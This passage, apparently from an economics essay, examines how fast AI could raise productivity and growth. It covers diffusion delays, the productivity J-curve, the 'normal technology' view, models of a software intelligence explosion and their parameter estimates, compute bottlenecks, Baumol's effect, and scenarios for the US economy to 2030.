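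The table of 10,000 firms can show how such a delay affects output. Suppose all firms start at the same size, and each gains nothing from the tool for four years and then produces 50% more. At the end of year 8, 60% of firms use the tool, but only the 15% that adopted it by year 4 have gained from it, so total output is 7.6% higher. Without the delay it would be 30% higher, a level it doesn't reach until year 12. By then almost every firm uses the tool, and anyone who looked only at adoption would think the process was over, although 40% of the eventual gain in output is still to come.

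### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of the country's output. When its staff spend months redesigning procedures, retraining and cleaning up data, they are also building something that will be useful for years, but most of that work never appears in the national accounts as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018; revised version published 2021) shows that measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are making these investments and too high later, when they collect the benefits. The curve is named after this dip and rise.

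A hypothetical firm uses $100 of labour and equipment in every period and, before reorganising, produced goods worth $100 per period. In period 1 it diverts $10 of these inputs to reorganising. In period 2 everyone returns to normal work, and the firm produces goods worth $120. The improved organisation is also an input in period 2. If it lasts for one period and has to earn a 10% return, it costs $11.

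| | Measured output | Measured input | Measured productivity | Full output | Full input | Adjusted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Period 1 | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Period 2 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 | 120 | 111 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity fell by 10% and then rose by a third, while adjusted productivity stayed flat and then rose by 8%.

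Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. The gap had been 11.3% at the end of 2004, so the official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. In 2018 they found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

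The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. We would expect a dip if firms were reorganising around a valuable technology, but also if they were wasting time on a useless one. To tell these apart early, we would have to measure the reorganisation itself, for example the hours staff spend on it. The model also doesn't predict how long the dip should last. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to show up in the productivity data in five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer has spent ten years building an AI company, Collective[i], and bases the claim partly on its customers, who he says see problems fixed in weeks rather than years. That is some evidence about individual projects, but customers of an AI company are unlikely to be typical firms.

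### The case for AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

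*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to economic effect into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and social norms adapt. Narayanan's slides for the paper use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, people who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and software tailored to each user would be the final adaptation. Different limits apply to the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause sudden changes in organisations, laws or norms.

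They expect safety concerns to keep adoption slow where mistakes are dangerous. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis. These examples are evidence of slow adoption in medicine and criminal justice, but they have little bearing on fields where errors do little harm and are easy to spot.

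Building good products also takes time, because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them crash millions of times. Much of what office workers know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry or even each firm. The delay depends on the field. Parts of programming are more like chess than driving, because a computer can check a program against a set of tests in seconds.

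People need time to change their habits, even when a good product exists. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that each hour with AI was about 25% more productive. These figures are more than two years old, but they show how much a count of users can overstate the effect on output.

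Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that once AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that AI can't yet do. They conclude that AI won't automate a large part of the economy all at once, and that its effects will reach different industries at different times. They think this would hold even if AI methods improved at unlimited speed, because most of the delay occurs outside the laboratory.

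They stressed in a September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. A new model's performance, whether disappointing or impressive, is therefore not evidence for or against their view. This makes the view hard to test with benchmarks, so the useful evidence has to come from how firms use AI and what they gain. In 2026 the two coauthored with others a paper on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the paper proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets nine bookings out of ten right is fairly accurate, but if nobody can predict which one it will get wrong, someone still has to check all ten.

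### How AI differs from electric motors

Electricity needed power stations, cables and new wiring before anyone could use it. AI reaches people through the internet, on computers and phones they already own, so much of the delay David described doesn't apply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as an example of how slowly users change, but it also shows that a product change can remove a barrier overnight when the barrier is only a menu that people ignore, whereas redesigning a hospital's procedures takes longer.

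Unlike electric motors, AI might also help with its own installation. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's databases, document existing procedures and teach staff how to use it. If these tasks take up most of the time needed to reorganise, firms could reorganise much faster than they did around electricity. AI will help less if most of that time goes on negotiating between departments, changing regulations or deciding who is liable for mistakes. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although better equipment has long existed. In 2025 installing AI still needed people, and OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere put it to use.

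New firms can design their work around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories could with electric motors, and take customers from older firms that are slow to change. But new firms need time to grow. If they began with 1% of an industry's output and doubled in size every two years, while the older firms stayed the same size, they would overtake the older firms after about 13 years. If they doubled every year, it would take between six and seven years. New firms can probably overtake older ones fastest in software, where a small firm can serve many customers, and slowest in fields such as banking and medicine, where a newcomer needs licences and the trust of its customers.

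*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a more general objection. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the evidence so far, since a slow start is compatible with almost any later path, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting the later stages to be slow as well.

Those reasons matter most if AI has to learn from use in the real world. *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely in its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from a long exchange between research and practice, in which each stage has to wait for feedback from the others. They doubt that AI systems that improve their own design could escape these limits, but acknowledge that their whole thesis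 is more likely to be wrong if such systems arrive.

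## Fast takeoff: when AI output speeds up the making of better AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for a takeoff. He supposed that a machine could outdo the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote, in a passage that Ord quotes, that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

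This is a reason to expect repeated improvement, but not to expect each improvement to be as large as the last or to come as quickly. If better designs become hard enough to find, the machines will keep improving themselves, but more and more slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore distinguish automating AI research from accelerating AI progress, and work out when automation would cause acceleration.

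### What counts as fast

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff as the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence far surpasses people. AI Impacts lists Bostrom's categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The length of takeoff depends heavily on what counts as AGI. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder form of it, so they also expect a longer wait for superintelligence.

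Under a test the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since output must grow 19% a year to double in four years, compared with about 3% now.

The online discussion *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can perfectly replace human workers and its output triples every year. The table shows the calculation, with human output fixed at 100.

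| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling starts in year 4. Output rises by 98% in the four years before it, and any ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Even so, annual growth goes from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling would start when total output was only 150, and the takeoff would be fast by the same test.

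Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last 20 years, would happen in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028. In the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. In the slow view, AI has to automate physical work too before the feedback becomes strong, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or to keep its old pace instead of stagnating. Cotra thinks this disagreement now explains most of the dispute about AI risk, because even many sceptics expect AGI soon.

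The definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose AI went from AGI to superintelligence over a weekend, but laboratories still had to run experiments and builders had to put up factories, so physical technology advanced by two years per calendar year and world output never grew by more than 6% a year. This would be a fast takeoff under Bostrom's categories but close to no takeoff by Cotra's measure. Christiano's test would not apply, since output would never double in one year or in four.

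### The feedback equation

Most recent models of takeoff start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort. Researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is normally below 1. If λ is 0.65, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by 57%. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If β is 0.5, doubling A lowers the growth rate by 29% when research effort stays the same.

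Steady growth in A therefore takes more and more researchers, and AI research could provide its own. Suppose AI does all the work on a fixed number of chips, and A measures how efficiently it runs. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. R is then proportional to A, and we can replace one with the other:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which shortens or lengthens the next doubling. The table shows three cases with β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

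| Doubling | λ = 0.65 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 10.8 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 5th | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| 10th | 4.7 months | 12 months | 30.6 months |
| **All ten** | **6.5 years** | **10 years** | **16.7 years** |

With λ at 0.65, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last, as in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. With λ at 0.35, each takes about 11% longer than the last. Even then, AI software becomes about a thousand times better in 17 years, so AI can improve a great deal without meeting the condition for a takeoff.

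The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the research, because a 1% improvement in AI then raises research effort by less than 1%. If it raises effort by e%, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λe−β), so growth accelerates only if λe is greater than β. With λ at 0.65 and β at 0.5, e has to exceed 0.77. AI could therefore write nearly all of a company's code without setting off a takeoff, if something other than coding limited the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that research productivity has risen by at most 9% for each point models gain on a capabilities index, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15% per point.

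The equation also uses one number, A, for two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of the same AI, while greater capability lets each copy do things that no copy could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has one parameter for how much more AI research labour each chip supplies as technology improves, and another for how much the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more AI researchers, but they can do only the same tasks as before. Ord therefore says that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion". These models may understate what could happen, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

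### Loops through software, chips and the economy

If the number of chips is fixed, the feedback runs only through software. AI finds better algorithms, training methods or data, and the company uses the improved AI in the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this loop because it has the shortest delay. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately.

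It could also run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to one working day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

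The loop through chips is slower. AI already helps engineers design chips, but manufacturing a new chip and installing it in data centres typically takes years. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. At that pace, efficiency would double five times while a company waited two years for a new chip. The chip loop could still keep progress going after the easy software improvements run out. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, included hardware research and spending on chips in a 2023 report. In 2026, Davidson and three economists found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth even if some tasks stayed hard to automate.

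The widest loop runs through the whole economy. AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in chips, factories, power plants and research. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explains why growth could accelerate. If an economy doubled its workers, machines and buildings, it would produce twice as much with the same technology. But it would also have twice as many researchers, who would improve the technology, so output would more than double. This rarely causes acceleration today because a country can't double its workforce by investing more, but it could if AI were able to do the work of people. Epoch AI thinks AI is about as likely as not to lead to growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the century.

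This loop is slow because it requires construction and the kind of reorganisation that delayed the benefits of electricity. A smaller version already operates inside AI companies, which use their revenue and investors' money to buy more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the different loops add up, and progress accelerates when the total exceeds 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the revenue and investment loops had a combined strength of 0.4, the total would be 1.1, so progress would accelerate even though neither part would be enough alone. The acceleration would probably take years because it would depend on the slower loops.

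A takeoff in software might also do little for the economy at first. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI could become extremely good at improving them while learning much more slowly to do work where data are scarce and mistakes take months to show. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it to solve old mathematical puzzles while messier fields progress slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the search for new ideas.

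### Estimates of λ/β

The software loop accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. Past growth gives one way to estimate this ratio. As long as A grows at a steady rate, the feedback equation implies that

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues use figures with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, which puts the ratio at exactly 1, the threshold. But they also cite an estimate of tenfold efficiency gains a year, which would raise the ratio to 2.1. Their measure of research effort includes computing power as well as people, so the ratio for labour alone would be lower.

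Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated λ/β for three subfields of AI in 2025, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. In two subfields, the 90% range includes values below 1. The average estimates were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If AI research were fully automated and these values held, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

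A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress, when we would expect them to duplicate some work. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power, which was growing quickly over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias λ/β upwards.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjust this figure for the ways a takeoff would differ.

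| Adjustment | λ/β afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives to offer new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

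The final figure is close to 1, and each adjustment involves a good deal of judgement. Without the adjustment in the third row, which multiplies the estimate by about 1.45, the result would be 0.8 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates at first. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which points towards acceleration but is far from establishing it.

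Full automation would bring a one-time increase in speed whatever the value of λ/β. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. In their simple model, faster thinking multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5. The extra copies multiply it by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work, so progress becomes 15 times as fast overall. Their median estimate is lower, at 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements. If λ/β were exactly 1, software progress would then continue at about eight times its old speed without accelerating further.

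### Whether scarce computing power would stop the software loop

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

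How much this would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose research labour rises 100-fold while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is 1 and both inputs are equally important, total research effort rises tenfold. If σ is 0, every experiment needs fixed amounts of both, so the extra labour adds nothing. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and say that this assumption is important.

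Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. Their baseline model suggests that labour can replace computing power fairly easily, so the software loop could accelerate on the chips companies already have. In a second model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, their estimate of σ was close to 0. The data were limited, and the result depends almost entirely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

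There is some evidence that they can't. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training had been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

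capability = T × the smaller of A and T

T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more chips. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power experiments need, but this wouldn't help if each new system needed proportionally larger experiments.

Davidson and Houlden reply that progress has continued even though companies have not been running more and more experiments at the largest scale. Companies' budgets have grown, but so has the size of the largest models. So companies can make progress with a roughly constant number of such experiments, but this doesn't show that they could speed up by adding researchers, which a takeoff requires.

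Surveys provide more direct support. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If so, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would achieve six times as much, before allowing for duplicated work. That would leave plenty of room for a software takeoff. But the researchers were guessing, and a takeoff would reduce the computing power per researcher by a factor of hundreds or thousands, far beyond anything they have experienced.

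Cunningham and colleagues recommend that a company test this by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. The experiment would be expensive, but varying the number of AI agents instead of people would make it cheaper. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

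### Training time and physical limits

Even with enough chips, a large training run can last three months or more. Ord calls the length of each round of the loop the "generation time", and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it stayed at three months, there could be only four generations of AI a year, although the improvement from one generation to the next might keep getting larger.

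Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. They can also use efficiency gains to train faster. If training became ten times as efficient, a run that now takes 90 days would take nine, provided the company accepted an equally capable model. Davidson and Houlden simulated a version in which companies use part of their progress to train faster, and their main conclusions held.

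Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, models now learn from their own attempts. Much of AI research suits the same method, since an AI agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment.

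Software efficiency also has a ceiling, because no program could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. Some parts of AI software may be near that ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, engineers can at most double its speed. The overall ceiling is probably much higher. Davidson and Houlden estimate that human learning over a lifetime takes about 10^24 computing operations, and suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28. Software could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain, and it could improve further, since people spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their work. With a lot of guesswork, they place the ceiling between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of that first system. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement.

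The ceiling affects the pace of progress long before software reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, λ/β falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. If software could become at most 10 billion times better, progress would speed up until software was roughly 50 times better and then slow down.

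Using ranges for all these quantities, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They think compressing thirty years into one would require a radically new approach to AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise against trusting the exact numbers. Even their more dramatic outcomes would count as a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's categories.

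For the whole economy, the obvious limits are energy and land. Epoch AI estimates that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, and that people could build on roughly 100 times as much land as cities now cover. At growth of 30% a year, an economy that never became more efficient would use up the land in about 18 years and the energy in 26. That is enough time for explosive growth, although Epoch AI acknowledges that earlier accelerations ran into limits fairly soon.

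Governments could slow a takeoff before physical limits do. Epoch AI considers regulation one of the best arguments against explosive growth, because large training runs are hard to hide, but it expects the economic and military rewards to weaken restrictions over time. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations slow the loops that need new chips, but they have much less effect on the software loop, which a company could run on the chips it already has.

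## How slow tasks limit the effect of fast ones

AI research could accelerate as much as the boldest forecasts predict while the rest of the economy grew only modestly faster than it does today. Something similar has already happened with computers. In an article summarised in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but that its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electrification, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none seems to have changed the long-run rate.

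Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, steps that can hold back the whole result however well the others go. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because the cold had made its rubber seals brittle, and the quality of all the other parts made no difference. Much ordinary work also depends on steps that can't replace one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, so those slower steps become the bottleneck.

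### Constant elasticity and Cobb–Douglas

A bottleneck matters less when people can work around it. A firm with unlimited free video calls can cut down on business trips, but a hospital still needs nurses even if its paperwork is free and unlimited. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can replace slow tasks with fast ones. If fast tasks become 10% cheaper relative to slow ones and σ is 0.5, people use only about 5% more of them relative to slow tasks, so the fast tasks' share of spending falls. If σ is 1, people use about 10% more and the shares stay the same. If σ is above 1, spending shifts towards the fast tasks.

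A production function is a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. In the constant-elasticity version, σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

Y = [s × F^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output. F and S are the amounts of fast and slow work, each equal to 1 at the start, and s is the initial share of spending on fast tasks.

Suppose half of all work becomes 100 times faster. Then s is 0.5, F rises to 100 and S stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes

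Y = 1 / (0.5/F + 0.5/S) = 1 / (0.005 + 0.5) = 1.98

Total output nearly doubles. If the fast tasks became a million times faster, the 0.005 would shrink to almost nothing, but the 0.5 for the slow tasks would remain, so output can never more than double.

If σ is exactly 1, the formula requires dividing by zero. But as σ approaches 1, it turns into the Cobb–Douglas function, named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas:

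Y = F^s × S^(1−s) = 100^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 10

Output now rises tenfold and has no ceiling, because enough fast work can make up for any shortage of slow work. The simple form of Solow's growth model uses this function for capital and labour.

A smaller elasticity makes the ceiling much lower. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives the same figure for unlimited fast work if σ is 0.2. So the same technology could raise output by about a fifth or multiply it many times over, depending on the elasticity, which economists have not estimated precisely.

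These calculations also assume that everyone keeps doing the same kind of work. If people can move from the fast tasks to the slow ones, output in the example with σ at 0.5 rises 3.3-fold instead of 1.98-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the ceiling in this case, which it applies to AI research:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If α and σ are both 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold.

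### Baumol's effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how spending shifts toward work that doesn't get faster. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but hairdressers' pay has had to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would have left. Haircuts have therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people cut back on haircuts by a smaller percentage than the relative price rises, a growing share of spending goes to hairdressers.

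The table continues the example in which σ is 0.5 and people can move between tasks. Half of all work becomes 100 times faster, and then speeds up 100-fold twice more.

| Speed of the fast half | Total output | Gain from the latest hundredfold improvement | Fast half's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 50% |
| 100 | 3.31 | 231% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3.92 | 19% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.99 | 2% | 0.1% |

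After the first improvement, people use about 18 times as much fast work as before but spend a much smaller share of their money on it. By Hulten's rule, further savings on a small share of costs add little to output. If the technology kept improving a hundredfold every ten years, it would add nearly 13% a year to output in the first decade, 1.7% in the second and 0.2% in the third.

Artificial light has become cheap in much the same way. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Coyle, 2026) cites research by the economist William Nordhaus showing that the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to less than half a second in the late twentieth. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of UK GDP, and printing 0.5%, so making either even cheaper would add little to growth.

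Baumol's effect alone would have made growth fade long ago. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with steadily improving machines. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

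Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with σ well below 1. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The critique *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but it predicts at least 30% by then because it forecasts earlier automation. Even a model built around weak links can produce explosive growth if automation eventually reaches every task.

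### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's own institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a constant-elasticity function to estimate how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. They set the elasticity, σ, at 0.5, but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Their model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which means management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest do work such as construction, cooking and personal care, which AI doesn't affect directly. Each task, such as reviewing contracts, consists of many separate cases. As in Acemoglu's calculation, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly a product of four numbers:

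labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of cases done with AI × gain per case

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which corresponds to a gain of 57% per case.

GDP rises by much more than 3% because firms invest in more computers and data centres to do the work that AI takes over from people. In the middle scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so this adds more than 5% to output and brings the total GDP gain to 8.3%.

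| Scenario for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
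| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2% and unemployment 3.8%. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and did 10% of the cases within them, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share rises to 30% in three and a half years.

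Unemployment depends partly on how easily people can change occupation. A software engineer who loses a job can't quickly become an electrician, and Korinek and colleagues assume that such moves are hardest in the extreme scenario. That scenario also shows Baumol's effect on wages. Pay in occupations that AI doesn't affect is 34% higher than it would have been without AI, because those workers now do the scarce part of production. Cognitive workers' pay is 11.5% lower.

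Capital can be a bottleneck too. GDP is 32% higher in the extreme scenario, but it would be 21% higher if investors responded much less to higher returns, and 43% higher if they supplied unlimited capital at today's rate of return.

The 15.4% growth in this model comes from a level effect that is still under way, as AI spreads quickly and does more in each case, rather than from a takeoff. Korinek and colleagues left out the research feedback in which AI helps to build better AI. AI does increase the money available for research, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, an estimate they say is probably too low. They also left out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

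Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a different model with bottlenecks, called GATE, in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The ceiling formula helps explain how. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, so automating 30% of tasks could raise output at most about 2.5-fold. That increase would mean growth of 20% a year if it took five years, but less than 2% a year if it took fifty. Slow tasks limit how far output can rise, but output can still grow very fast before it reaches that limit.

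Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and nearly all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far. But the effect would be small at this stage even in the extreme scenario.

### What double-digit growth would require

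Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. If machines can do the work themselves, capital no longer has the diminishing returns of Solow's model. Suppose that each year capital produces output worth 60% of its own value, people reinvest 40% of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out. The capital stock then grows by 0.6 × 40% − 5% = 19% a year, and output grows at the same rate, even if technology never improves.

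They doubt that this will happen soon, because they think five assumptions would all have to hold:

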